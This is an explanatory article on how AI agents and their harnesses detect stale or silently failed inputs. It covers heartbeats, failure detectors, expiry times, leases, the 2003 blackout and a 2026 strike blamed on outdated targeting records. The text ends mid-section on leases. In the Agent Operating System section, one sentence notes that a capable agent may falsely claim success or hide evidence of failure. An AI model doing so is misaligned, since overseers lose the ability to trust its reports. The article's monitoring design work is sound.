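# How AI agents can detect that their inputs or world model have silently gone stale

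## What it means for an input to go stale unnoticed

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling outside tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service, and acting on the results. Each action depends on information about the world, and the agent can keep relying on that information after it goes stale. Information is stale when the world has since changed in a way that matters to the task. Yesterday's stock count is stale for an agent about to promise the goods to a customer, but not for one summarizing yesterday's trade.

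Often nothing signals that an input has gone stale. A tool that has lost its connection may return an error, which the agent can react to, but it may also return an empty list or last week's number in the usual format. A failure that produces no error message or alarm is called a silent failure. Engineers who build computer networks met this problem long before language models existed, and much of the theory comes from their field. The problem is more complicated for agents, mainly because old information can reach them by so many routes.

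### Where old information enters an agent

A language model on its own only turns text into text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, assembles the text the model receives (its context), runs the tool calls the model requests and returns the results. Many harnesses also keep notes that the agent writes for later sessions. The agent also draws on what the model learned in training, which includes little or nothing after a date called the knowledge cutoff. The agent's world model is everything it takes to be true of its surroundings, whether that is stored in the notes, the context or the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

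A tool result can already be old when it arrives, if the service behind the tool returns a saved copy instead of a fresh reading. It can also become outdated later, because it stays in the context unchanged until the harness removes it. A price fetched at step 3 looks the same at step 60, even if the actual price has changed.

Notes have the same weakness over longer periods. An agent that writes "the test server is at this address" in March may open the note in June, and unless the note is dated, nothing in it shows that three months have passed. Facts in a model's weights usually have no date. The model can name a minister just as fluently whether that minister is still in office or left after the training cutoff.

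The harness can also introduce staleness. Programmers often write code that catches an error from a tool and substitutes an empty result so that the run can continue, which hides the failure. A harness may also write the current date into the context only when a session begins, so if the session lasts three days, the date becomes wrong.

### Four conditions that look alike

It helps to separate four situations, since they call for different remedies.

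- A dead source has stopped producing anything. An agent watches a queue of complaints about late deliveries, and the program that fills the queue crashed at noon. The queue is empty, and the agent reports a quiet afternoon.
- A frozen source still answers but keeps returning an old value. The sensor in a vaccine refrigerator has failed, and the device that relays its readings responds to every request with the last one, 4.1 °C, while the refrigerator warms up.
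- A live source can have an earlier reading that events have overtaken. An agent finds a free appointment at three o'clock. Another caller takes it, and ten minutes later the agent confirms the appointment to its own user.
- Some knowledge is old from the start. A model recommends a software function that the library's maintainers removed after the knowledge cutoff. At no point in the session was the advice right.

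Repeating the request helps only when the source has changed since the agent read it, as with the calendar, which would give the correct answer if the agent checked it again. A dead queue stays empty and the frozen sensor returns 4.1 °C again, so the agent needs evidence from outside the source. When the agent's knowledge was old from the start, nothing in the session prompts a check, because the agent has not seen anything change.

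Data that was wrong from the start, such as a mistyped address or a reading from a badly calibrated sensor, is not stale, and checking its age would not reveal the error.

### The four times of a datum

To say how old a piece of data is, one has to decide where to start counting. Four moments are available, and ordinary software tends to mix them up. Suppose that an agent manages supplies for a hospital pharmacy:

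| Time | Event | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| True | A pharmacist counts twelve boxes on the shelf | 08:00 |
| Recorded | A clerk types the count into the stock system | 09:30 |
| Received | The agent's tool fetches the record | 10:00 |
| Used | The agent promises twelve boxes to a ward | 10:20 |

The age of the data is the time between the moment when it was true of the world and the moment of use:

age = t(used) − t(true)

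Here it is 2 hours and 20 minutes, made up of 90 minutes before recording, 30 minutes before delivery and 20 minutes in the agent's own context. "True" here means the last moment somebody or something observed the fact. The boxes may have stayed on the shelf for days afterwards, or a nurse may have taken one at 08:01.

The harness can always measure the last of these delays because it has the result's arrival time, but that delay is only a lower bound on the information's age. A better estimate requires the time of the observation, and many records include only the time of the last edit. An agent that relied on the clerk's entry at 09:30 would put the age at 50 minutes. Copying makes this problem worse. If a nightly job rewrites every row in the stock system, each row gets a new edit time even though nobody has counted the stock again.

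Even critical systems can be slow to record changes. In 2003, the operators of the North American power grid shared the status of lines and generators through a common data exchange. Line owners had no deadline for reporting an outage to the exchange. Some companies reported outages immediately, and others updated their data once a day.

The same four times apply to facts from training: when an author observes something, when the author publishes it, when a developer includes the text in a training set, and when a user asks about it years later. A model with a 2025 cutoff can be trained on an article from 2019, so a fact it learned can be much older than the cutoff.

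The age of data doesn't by itself determine whether it is stale. The boiling point of water is old data and stays correct, while a share price can be stale after a second. The chance that data of a given age is stale depends on the change rate, which is how often, on average, the underlying fact changes.

### Why silence is hard to read

The main difficulty is that an agent receives nothing new both when a source has broken and when nothing has happened. For example, it would see an empty complaints queue after a crash, but also on a day when nobody complained.

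A small calculation shows how much silence can reveal. Suppose that a working source sends reports at random, r per hour on average, and that before the silence began there was a probability p that the source had died. A dead source is silent with certainty. A working one stays silent for t hours with probability e^(−rt). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source is dead, given t hours of silence, is

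P(dead | silence) = p / (p + (1 − p) · e^(−rt))

If p, the prior probability that a source has died, is 1% and the source normally sends one report an hour, five hours of silence raise that probability to about 60%. If it normally sends one report a day, the same silence raises it only to 1.2%. The most important sources often report rarely. An alarm for rare emergencies, for example, is silent nearly all the time. Systems therefore use heartbeats, messages that a sender emits at regular intervals only to show that it is working, and failure detectors, which decide from missing or late messages whether to suspect a failure.

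A frozen source can look the same as one measuring something stable. If a refrigerator sensor reads 4.1 °C for six hours, the sensor may be broken, or the refrigerator may be holding a steady temperature.

### The blackout of August 2003

On August 14, 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread through eight US states and into Canada, cutting electricity to 50 million people. American and Canadian investigators listed several direct causes, including a "silent failure" of the alarm function at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility (The Register, 2004).

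FirstEnergy's control room depended on an energy management system, software that gathers measurements from lines and substations and raises an alarm when a switch changes state or a value crosses a limit. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. Shortly afterwards, the alarm program stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up until its buffers overflowed. The operators received no sign of this. An alarm system can be set up to warn of its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such function, even though the alarm program had failed before.

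At 14:27 a major line, Star-South Canton, tripped (disconnected automatically) and reconnected. A neighboring utility, American Electric Power, called FirstEnergy about it at 14:32. The FirstEnergy operator's alarm system had failed, so he had no alarm or log entry for the event. He trusted that absence over the correct report and dismissed the call as inaccurate or irrelevant to his system.

At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm program failed. Its software moved automatically to a backup machine, including the alarm program, which was still stalled. The backup failed at 14:54. Both failures sent automatic pages to the IT staff, who did not notify the control room. By 15:08 they had restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed that all expected processes were running. The staff believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen even though it was running.

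Three major lines went out of service between 15:05 and 15:41 after touching trees that had grown too tall. Their loads were 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. A control room operator first told the IT staff about the missing alarms at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid one.

Most of FirstEnergy's data was fresh during this time. Apart from the alarms, the system generally went on collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighboring companies. If the operators had known that the alarms had stopped, they could have checked the displays one by one, though this would have been slow. They did not know, so they took the absence of alarms as evidence that conditions were normal.

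Other inputs also went stale that afternoon. While both servers were down, the paper charts in the control room kept scrolling and the pens drew the last valid measurement as a flat line. Investigators found no indication that any operator noticed. At 15:35 American Electric Power asked a neighboring grid operator to start arranging relief for the Star-South Canton line, whose load had exceeded its normal rating but not its emergency rating. The company did not know that another line, Hanna-Juniper, had failed three minutes earlier. The regional coordinator, Midwest ISO, had a computer model of the grid that did not include the outage of a different line. Its software produced a usable analysis only at 15:41, after staff had entered that outage by hand.

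The importance of the alarm failure is disputed. NERC, the industry's reliability council, rejected explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) and placed the causes in the decisions and omissions of people and organizations. The untrimmed trees and the missing check on the alarms support that view. But the official investigators concluded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. The operators had no reason to do that while they believed the system was working normally, and the dead alarms largely explain why they believed it.

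### The strike on a school in Minab

A recent case involves both stale records and AI-enabled software, though important parts of it remain unsettled. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children; some other reports give 123 children. The site was once part of an Iranian naval base, but a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, according to an analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a US analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, and nobody corrected the database in several later reviews. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated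 intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* hold people responsible. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US coverage, some staff at US Central Command had expected Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, to flag outdated information, but Palantir's position is that it is responsible neither for the underlying data nor for identifying flaws in the intelligence. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, 2026, so the public account of the causes rests largely on unnamed officials. If that account is right, a correct observation existed for almost seven years before the strike, in a system that did not feed the target list.

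## Heartbeats and timeouts: noticing that a source has died

A heartbeat makes silence easier to interpret because it gives the receiver a schedule to check against. If a complaints queue is supposed to send a heartbeat every ten seconds, a minute without one is strong evidence of a fault, even on a day when nobody complains.

In an AI agent, the harness has to check for missed heartbeats, because a language model computes only while it is producing text and cannot run a timer between calls. The harness can record when each heartbeat arrived and add a line such as "last heartbeat 4 minutes ago" to whatever it passes to the model from that source.

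### Fixed timeouts

In the simplest failure detector, the sender emits a heartbeat at a fixed interval, and the receiver restarts a timer whenever one arrives. If the timer runs out first, the receiver "suspects" the sender, the field's term for treating it as dead. If a heartbeat arrives later, the receiver withdraws the suspicion.

The designer has to choose the length of the timeout. Suppose that heartbeats leave every 10 seconds, that the network loses 1% of them independently of one another, and that the rest arrive almost at once:

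| Timeout | Losses in a row that cause a false alarm | Average time between false alarms | Longest wait after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 s | 1 | 17 minutes | 11 s |
| 21 s | 2 | 28 hours | 21 s |
| 31 s | 3 | 117 days | 31 s |

Each extra ten seconds of waiting makes false alarms about a hundred times rarer if heartbeat losses are independent, but on real networks losses cluster. In *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004) sent almost six million heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan over one week, about ten per second. Only 0.4% were lost, but the longest run of losses covered 1,093 heartbeats, or about two minutes, even though neither computer had failed. A gap that long would have been practically impossible if losses had been independent.

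The right timeout also depends on what the agent does when it suspects a source has died. A false alarm every day is acceptable if the agent only switches to a backup source, but not if it cancels orders when a supplier's feed goes quiet.

### Why slow and dead look the same

*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) defines the two properties that the theory of failure detectors starts from, completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every process that crashes and keeps suspecting it. Accuracy limits false suspicions, and in its strongest form it means that the detector never suspects a process before that process crashes. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a detector can be complete by always suspecting every process or accurate by never suspecting any.

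The two conflict when message delays have no upper limit. Suppose the receiver declares the sender dead after T seconds of silence. The sender may have crashed, or it may be working and have sent a heartbeat that takes T + 1 seconds to arrive. The receiver observes the same thing in both cases up to time T, so it may be wrong if it declares the sender dead, and it may miss a crash if it doesn't. Raising T doesn't help, because the delay can be longer still.

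Chandra and Toueg therefore accepted detectors that make mistakes. In the implementation they outline, the receiver lengthens its timeout for a sender each time it discovers that it wrongly suspected that sender of crashing. On many practical systems, this eventually stops premature timeouts, at least long enough to finish the task. They also designed their algorithms so that a malfunctioning detector could halt progress but could not make the processes reach conflicting decisions.

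The same principle is useful for agents. Suppose an agent gets no answer from a payment service, decides that it is dead and pays through a second service. If the first service was only slow, the customer pays twice. Pausing, or checking the payment's status with the first service once it responded, would only have delayed the payment.

### Measuring how good a detector is

"Eventually" is too weak a promise for most uses, since a detector that notices a crash an hour late still satisfies completeness. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, replaced it with three quantities:

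- Detection time (T_D) runs from the crash to the moment when the receiver begins to suspect the sender for good.
- Mistake recurrence time (T_MR) runs from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next.
- Mistake duration (T_M) is the time the detector takes to correct a false suspicion.

The last two are both needed because detectors can be right equally often and still behave differently. In an example from the paper, one detector alternates between 12 units of correct trust and 4 units of false suspicion. Another alternates between 3 and 1. Both are right 75% of the time, but the second raises four times as many false alarms. An agent that consults the detector now and then cares mainly about the chance that the answer is correct at a random moment, which is

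P_A = 1 − E(T_M) / E(T_MR)

where E stands for the average. An agent that restarts its work at every suspicion cares more about the number of alarms.

Chen and colleagues also found two flaws in the ordinary timeout, both because its timer starts when the previous heartbeat arrives. An unusually fast heartbeat starts the timer early, which makes a false alarm about the next one more likely. If the last heartbeat before a crash is badly delayed, the timer starts late, so the worst-case detection time is the timeout plus the longest possible message delay, which can be orders of magnitude longer than the average delay.

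Their remedy is to fix the checking times in advance. The sender emits heartbeats every η seconds, and the receiver makes its i-th check δ seconds after the scheduled sending time of heartbeat i. It trusts the sender if heartbeat i or any later one has arrived. The receiver therefore detects a crash within δ + η seconds, however the network behaves. Among all detectors with the same heartbeat rate and the same bound on detection time, this one has the highest P_A. The basic version requires synchronized clocks.

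The paper works through an example in which the detector must detect a crash within 30 seconds, make at most one mistake a month on average, and correct it within a minute on average. With 1% message loss and an average delay of 0.02 seconds, a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and a δ of 20.03 seconds meet these requirements. By the time of each check, the sender has sent three relevant heartbeats, the last less than a tenth of a second earlier. A false alarm occurs only if none of the three has arrived, and the probability of that is about two in a million.

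That calculation assumes that each heartbeat is lost or delayed independently of the others. This was not true on the link between Switzerland and Japan, where a two-minute burst of losses would have triggered this detector too. The bound on detection time still holds during such bursts, but the detector may make mistakes more often than once a month.

### A level of suspicion instead of a verdict

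A timeout gives every user of a detector the same yes-or-no answer. Hayashibara and colleagues proposed a detector that outputs a number, φ (phi), which rises as the silence continues, so that each application can set its own threshold. In their example, a program that hands out jobs to other computers stops sending new jobs to a silent computer at a low φ, gives that computer's unfinished jobs to others at a moderate φ, and removes the computer from its list at a high φ.

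The receiver keeps the arrival times of recent heartbeats (the last 1,000 in most of the tests) and computes the mean and standard deviation of the intervals between them. It then assumes that intervals follow a normal distribution and calculates

φ = −log₁₀ P_later(t)

where t is the time since the last heartbeat and P_later(t) is the probability that a heartbeat would arrive more than t after the previous one. A φ of 1 corresponds to a probability of 10%, a φ of 2 to 1% and a φ of 3 to 0.1%.

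Suppose that intervals average 10 seconds. The second column below assumes a regular sender, with a standard deviation of 1 second, and the third an erratic one, with a standard deviation of 3:

| Time since last heartbeat | φ, regular sender | φ, erratic sender |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 12 s | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 13 s | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| 15 s | 6.5 | 1.3 |

When the regular sender has been silent for 13 seconds, the silence is three standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution gives a probability of 0.00135 for a longer interval, so φ is −log₁₀(0.00135), or about 2.9. At 15 seconds, five standard deviations above the mean, the probability is 0.00000029 and φ is 6.5, though a silence of that length is not unusual for the erratic sender.

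These probabilities should not be taken literally, because they come from a normal distribution, which describes small variations in delay but not lost messages. If the network drops a single heartbeat from the regular sender, the gap grows to 20 seconds and φ reaches about 23, which implies odds of one in 10²³. But if the network loses 1% of messages, such a gap occurs about once in a hundred heartbeats, which corresponds to a φ of 2. In the week-long test, false alarms caused by single lost heartbeats largely disappeared only when the threshold rose from 8 to 12, although a threshold of 8 nominally allows one mistake in a hundred million.

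In the same test, φ performed about as well as the detector of Chen and colleagues, slightly better at settings for fast detection and slightly worse at cautious ones, so its advantage was flexibility. The method is widely used. One implementation, *PhiAccrualFailureDetector* in Apache Pekko, a toolkit for distributed programs, still assumes a normal distribution. Some practitioners doubt the method is worth the trouble. A developer's ticket, Assembla's *Replace the PhiAccrualDetector with a simple timeout detector*, argues that measured delays are not normally distributed in general and that users want to know how long a system takes to respond, not the probability that it is up.

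A detector that adapts to the network can also become more tolerant of a source that deteriorates gradually. When heartbeats become slow or irregular, the mean and variance of the intervals between them grow, and the detector waits longer before suspecting a failure, as Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* explains. A fixed upper limit on the silence, whatever the value of φ, guards against this.

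### Push, polling and indirect probes

Heartbeats are a push method, in which the sender sends updates without waiting for a request. In polling, the receiver has to request each update. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a proposed standard for reporting the state of AI agents, give several reasons to prefer push. If M observers each poll N agents, traffic grows as N × M, while pushing to one shared server avoids this. Polling also requires observers to reach every agent, and many agents sit behind firewalls that block incoming connections. Finally, polling misses any change that begins and ends between two polls.

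Polling still suits an agent that needs a source only occasionally. The agent can ask just before it uses the data, and a reply shows that messages get through in both directions. But a missing reply is as ambiguous as a missing heartbeat, and the agent still needs a timeout.

In both methods, a fault on the connection between two machines looks like the death of one of them. SWIM, a protocol for groups of computers that monitor one another, reduces this problem with indirect probes. Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017), in *Lifeguard*, describe the procedure:

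1. In each period, every member picks another member and sends it a short message, a ping.
2. If no acknowledgment arrives in time, it asks k other members to ping the same target and forward any answer.
3. If none of them gets an answer by the end of the period, the member marks the target as suspected and spreads the suspicion through the group.
4. The target can refute the suspicion by announcing that it is alive. If no refutation arrives before a further timeout, the group declares it failed.

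SWIM also needs few messages. If every member of a 1,000-member group sent heartbeats to all the others, the group would exchange about a million messages per interval. SWIM needs about 2,000 when nothing is wrong, one ping and one acknowledgment per member. Detection does not slow down as the group grows. In the basic version, where members pick targets at random, the chance that at least one member of a group of N pings a dead one in a given period is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63%, in large groups. The expected time to first detection is therefore about 1.6 periods, according to lecture slides from the University of Illinois.

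All this assumes that the observer is working normally. Dadgar and colleagues ran SWIM on 100 virtual machines and overloaded some of them for five minutes. When only four were overloaded, healthy machines issued hundreds of false failure reports about other healthy machines. The overloaded machines were too slow to process acknowledgments and refutations that had already arrived, so they spread false suspicions.

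The Lifeguard extension has each member keep a score of its own health between 0 and 8. The score rises by one when a probe fails or when the member has to refute a suspicion that it has failed, and falls by one when a probe succeeds. The member multiplies its probe timeout by the score plus one, so a base of half a second can grow to 4.5 seconds. With Lifeguard, false reports began only when 16 machines were overloaded, and healthy machines began making them only when 32 were.

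A slow disk or a blocked process can also stop an agent's harness for a minute, making every feed look overdue when the harness resumes. When unrelated sources all go silent at once, the fault is most likely in the receiver or its connection.

### Sources that report only changes

Many feeds send a message only when something changes, such as a flight's departure gate or a customer's address. This saves traffic, but such a feed needs a separate heartbeat to show that it is still connected. If the prior probability that the source has died is again 1%, a few hours without an update barely change it. Three missing heartbeats raise it to 99.99%, assuming each heartbeat from a live source has an independent 1% chance of being lost.

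A heartbeat is more useful if it includes the number of the latest change. If a receiver's last update was number 417 and it then gets a heartbeat with number 418, it has missed an update, even though the source is alive.

Logs and traces of agent activity have the same ambiguity. Gosmar and colleagues point out that when an operation has no record, it may never have happened, the logging software may have dropped the record to save space, or the agent may have died.

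Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system, makes some of these absences explicit. It polls each target at regular intervals and stores the numbers it returns as time series. When a poll fails, or when a series that was in the previous response is missing from the new one, Prometheus writes a stale marker into each affected series. A query for the current value then returns nothing instead of the last known number. If a target attaches its own timestamps to its numbers, Prometheus by default writes no marker for them, and a query can return the last number for up to five minutes after the source has died.

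Returning nothing is safer than returning an old number, but it can still mislead. An alarm rule such as "more than 100 complaints waiting" does not fire when the series is missing. Prometheus therefore keeps a series called "up" that records whether the last poll of each target succeeded, and operators need a second rule to monitor it. An agent that queries Prometheus and receives an empty result should check "up" before it reports that there are no complaints.

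### A live process with a dead data path

A heartbeat is evidence only about the part of the program that sends it. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's diagnostics showed all expected processes running even though the alarm program had frozen. Engineers call this a gray failure, meaning that a component has partly stopped working and the usual checks miss it. *Orchestrating Cross Layer Anomaly Detection and Mitigation to Address Gray Failures* (2025) describes such failures as occurring constantly in production clouds.

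Huang, Guo and colleagues, in *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (2018), give an example from ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to coordinate their work. In one installation, a brief network problem and a programming error left a critical section of the leading server blocked, so clients could no longer write data. The leader kept exchanging heartbeats with the other servers, so the system, which could survive a leader crash, did not replace it.

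The clients could detect that something was wrong because their requests were timing out. Huang and colleagues used this observation to build a tool called Panorama. It analyzes a program's source code and inserts instructions that report an error whenever a call to another component fails. It then pools the reports from different callers and assesses each type of operation by a majority rule that favors recent evidence. Panorama detected each of 15 reproduced real gray failures in under 7 seconds, while the existing detectors caught only one, after 86 seconds. It slowed the monitored systems by less than 3%.

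Reports from callers also have gaps. Callers produce no evidence about a component they aren't using. If a buffer accepts requests on behalf of a dead component, callers see success and report the component as healthy, so Panorama needs special handling for that pattern.

A heartbeat tests more of the system when it travels the same path as the data. Suppose customers enter complaints in a web form, a program copies them to a queue, and an agent's harness reads the queue. A heartbeat from a separate thread of the copying program shows only that the process exists. A heartbeat from the program's main loop shows that the loop is still running. A dummy complaint, entered in the web form every few minutes and removed by the harness before the model reads the queue, tests every stage in between. Even this kind of test would not reveal a frozen sensor, because the path can work correctly while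 the sensor keeps sending its last reading.

### What the 2026 proposals for agents do

Most existing health checks report a process as either healthy or unhealthy. Steinder and Franke (2026) argue in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that such checks were designed for programs that report their status faithfully, while a sufficiently capable agent may falsely claim success or hide evidence of failure. They conclude that the platform has to provide reliability because an agent's own code cannot guarantee it.

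In the Agent Status Protocol, which Gosmar and colleagues published as a draft in October 2026, each agent declares a heartbeat interval between 1 and 300 seconds and sends its heartbeats to a status server. The server marks an agent "unreachable" after 2.5 intervals without a message, which allows for one lost heartbeat and some delay. The agent's last known task stays visible, but the server should label it as stale. In the paper's example, an agent with a 10-second interval sends its last message at 17:01:39 and becomes unreachable at 17:02:04. At the longest permitted interval, detection would take 12.5 minutes.

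Several features address gray failures. The draft recommends that an agent send heartbeats from its main work loop and include a counter that increases whenever it completes a step, such as a model call or a tool call. If an agent has work in progress and its counter doesn't increase for longer than a period it declared in advance, not counting time spent waiting for a person's approval, the server marks the agent "stalled". Other agents can report that their calls to an agent are timing out, and the server shows those reports next to the agent's own.

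A main loop that sends heartbeats, as recommended, may block while it waits for a language model to respond. If the wait lasts 40 seconds, an agent with a 10-second heartbeat interval becomes "unreachable" during normal work. The developer has to either write the loop so that it can send heartbeats while it waits or choose a longer interval and accept slower detection. Heartbeats sent during the wait again show only that the process is alive, so the developer needs the step counter to tell whether the work is advancing.

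The protocol also covers an agent's inputs less well than the agent itself. An agent can report "dependency-down" when a tool it requires stops responding, but only if it notices. If a dead tool returns an empty list, the agent can keep sending heartbeats on time and completing steps, so it appears healthy.

Gosmar and colleagues report no measurements, so the protocol's detection times and false-alarm rates with real agents are unknown. They suggest a possible first trial with two or three agents that would include a deliberately delayed response, a timeout and an interruption of status reporting. The protocol's 2.5-interval rule is a fixed timeout, which adaptive detectors were designed to improve on.

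## Age, expiry times and leases: deciding how old is too old

A heartbeat shows whether a source is working, but a reading from a working source can still go stale after it arrives. An agent that fetched a price an hour ago needs to know how long it can keep using it. This limit is usually set by a time to live (TTL), a fixed period after which the agent must check again. If the TTL is too long, the agent acts on stale data, and if it is too short, the agent wastes time and money on requests that return the same answer. The right TTL depends on how often the fact changes and how much error the task can tolerate.

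### Age of information and age of incorrect information

Engineers who design sensor networks measure freshness with a quantity they call the age of information. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, define it as

Δ(t) = t − u(t)

where u(t) is the timestamp of the newest update that the receiver has at time t. If the timestamp records the moment of observation, this is the same as the age of a piece of data at the moment of use. Between updates, the age grows by one second per second. When an update arrives, the age drops, but only to the time that the update spent on the way, so it never reaches zero.

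Suppose a warehouse sends a stock count every 60 seconds and each count takes 5 seconds to arrive. The age of the receiver's latest count drops to 5 seconds at each arrival, climbs to 65 seconds just before the next one, and averages 35 seconds. Irregular updates raise the average age even if the warehouse sends just as many counts. If the intervals alternate between 20 and 100 seconds, the average rises to about 48 seconds, because the receiver spends most of its time in the long gaps.

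When updates are sent faster than the network can deliver them, they wait in a queue, and Yates and colleagues point out that sending them less often can then make the receiver's information fresher. The same can happen inside an agent. If status messages arrive every 10 seconds and the model takes 20 seconds to process each one, the backlog grows, and each message is older when the model reads it than the previous one was. When each message reports the whole current state, the harness can discard all but the newest.

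Age counts against data even when the data is still right. A monitor that received the reading "temperature normal" an hour ago has information that is an hour old, whether or not the machine has since overheated. Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, proposed a measure that stays at zero as long as the receiver's picture is correct. In its simplest form it is

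Δ(t) = t − V(t) if the receiver is wrong at time t, and 0 otherwise

where V(t) is the last moment when the receiver was right. If the monitor got its reading at 12:00 and the machine began to overheat at 12:50, then at 13:00 the age of information is 60 minutes and the age of incorrect information is 10 minutes. A plain error count would treat one minute of unnoticed overheating the same as ten hours of it, although the damage grows with time. The general version multiplies a function of the elapsed time by a function of the size of the error, so a designer can make long or large errors count for more.

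An agent cannot calculate the age of incorrect information while it works, because it would need to know the true state of the machine. Designers know that state in simulations, so they can use the measure there. A working agent has only the age of its data and an estimate of how often the underlying fact changes.

### From a change rate to an expiry time

Suppose that a fact changes at random moments, r times per day on average, and that the time of the last change has no influence on the time of the next. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The probability that no change occurs during a period of length a is e^(−ra), so this is also the probability that data of age a is still valid. If the agent can tolerate a probability ε that the data is stale, it needs

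1 − e^(−ra) ≤ ε

and solving for a gives the longest permissible age:

a = −ln(1 − ε) / r

If a fact changes once a week on average and a 5% chance that it has changed is acceptable, the maximum age is −ln(0.95) = 0.0513 weeks, or about 8.6 hours. The table gives the maximum age for other cases.

| Average time between changes | 1% tolerance | 5% tolerance | 20% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 36 seconds | 3 minutes | 13 minutes |
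| One week | 1.7 hours | 8.6 hours | 37 hours |
| One year | 3.7 days | 19 days | 81 days |

If only a small probability of staleness is tolerable, the longest acceptable age is roughly that probability multiplied by the average time between changes. This limit is much shorter than most people would guess. If a fact changes once a week on average, a copy with a one-week TTL has a 63% chance of being stale by the time it expires. The right tolerance depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

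Age is measured from the time of the observation, so a stock count that is three hours old when the agent receives it has 5.6 of the 8.6 hours left.

The limit also shrinks when an action depends on several facts. If ten facts each change weekly and independently, the probability that all ten are still valid is e^(−10ra), and the longest age for a 5% tolerance falls to 52 minutes. An agent planning a trip from ten separately fetched prices and timetables therefore needs much fresher data than one answering a question about a single train.

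### Polling on a schedule

Search engines, data warehouses and agents with long-lived notes keep copies of outside data and refresh them at intervals. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how much of the time such a copy is current. If a fact changes at random and x is the average number of changes per polling interval, the copy is current for a fraction

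(1 − e^(−x)) / x

of the time. The formula is the average of e^(−rt) over one interval. For a fact that changes weekly and a program that polls daily, x is 1/7 and the copy is current about 93% of the time. This is an average over the day. Just after a poll the copy is certainly current, and just before the next one the probability is down to 87%.

If a program polls as often as a fact changes, its copy is current only 63% of the time, because some intervals contain several changes and others none, and because each change goes unnoticed until the next poll. To keep the copy current 80% of the time, the program has to poll about twice as often as the fact changes. Polling at random moments instead of regular intervals, at the same average rate, lowers the 63% to 50%.

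An agent with many facts to track and a limited number of requests has to decide which facts to refresh. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that checking all of them equally often always gives a fresher collection than checking each in proportion to how often it changes. In their example, one item changes nine times a day and another once a day, and the program can make one request a day. Refreshing the fast item keeps it current for an expected 1/36 of a day, because it soon changes again, while refreshing the slow item gains an expected 1/4 of a day. For five items that change one to five times a day, with five requests to share among them, the best schedule never refreshes the fastest one.

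That result assumes that all items are equally important. An agent that trades shares needs current share prices, even though they change quickly. It can leave them out of the regular schedule and fetch each price just before it trades.

### When changes are not random

To test the assumption that pages change at random, Cho and Garcia-Molina had a program visit about 720,000 pages on 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched those of a Poisson process. But daily visits could not show how often a page changed within a day, and four months was too short to measure pages that rarely changed. Some pages may also have changed on a regular schedule.

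Many of the facts that agents use change on a timetable. Suppose a restaurant publishes a new menu every Monday at 9:00. At a 5% tolerance, the formula sets a copy of the menu to expire after 8.6 hours, whenever the agent made it. But a copy made at 9:05 on Monday is good for almost a week, and one made at 8:55 is stale after five minutes. When the agent knows the timetable, the next scheduled change is a better expiry time than one calculated from an average.

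Changes also come in bursts. A flight's departure gate may stay the same for months and then change three times in one stormy evening, so its average rate of change is far too low an estimate for that evening. A single event can also change many facts at once. When a company merges two offices, the addresses, telephone numbers and opening hours in an agent's notes all go stale on the same day. The agent's own actions can also make its information stale. After it books the last seat, its earlier count of free seats is wrong, however recent.

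The rate of change is usually an estimate. A program that detects four changes in four months can infer a rate of about one a month. But a program that polls daily counts at most one change a day, even if there were ten, so it underestimates the rates of fast-changing facts and gives them expiry times that are too long.

### Leases

A TTL doesn't bind the source, which can change the data a second after sending it. The internet's domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, works this way. A name server attaches a TTL to each answer, but an address may change before the TTL runs out. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, observed that some other mechanism then has to detect and correct the error. They proposed a stronger arrangement for computers that share files, in which the server undertakes not to let a file change for a set time without the consent of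 those who hold copies. It works as follows:

1. A client requests a file. The server sends it together with a lease of, for example, 10 seconds.
2. During those 10 seconds, the client can read its own copy as often as it likes without contacting the server.
3. When the lease has lapsed, the client must renew it before it uses the copy again. If the file has changed in the meantime, the server sends the new version.
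4. When another client wants to change the file, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. A leaseholder that approves discards its copy. If one does not reply, the server waits until that lease has lapsed and then makes the change.

The server doesn't have to determine whether a silent client is slow or dead. Once the client's lease has lapsed, the change is safe in both cases, because even a slow client may no longer use its copy. To stay safe after a crash, the server only has to remember the longest lease it ever granted and refuse all changes for that long after restarting.

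For this to work, the two sides must agree on when the lease ends. The client's usable term is therefore shorter than the one the server granted:

usable term = granted term − delivery time − allowance for clock error

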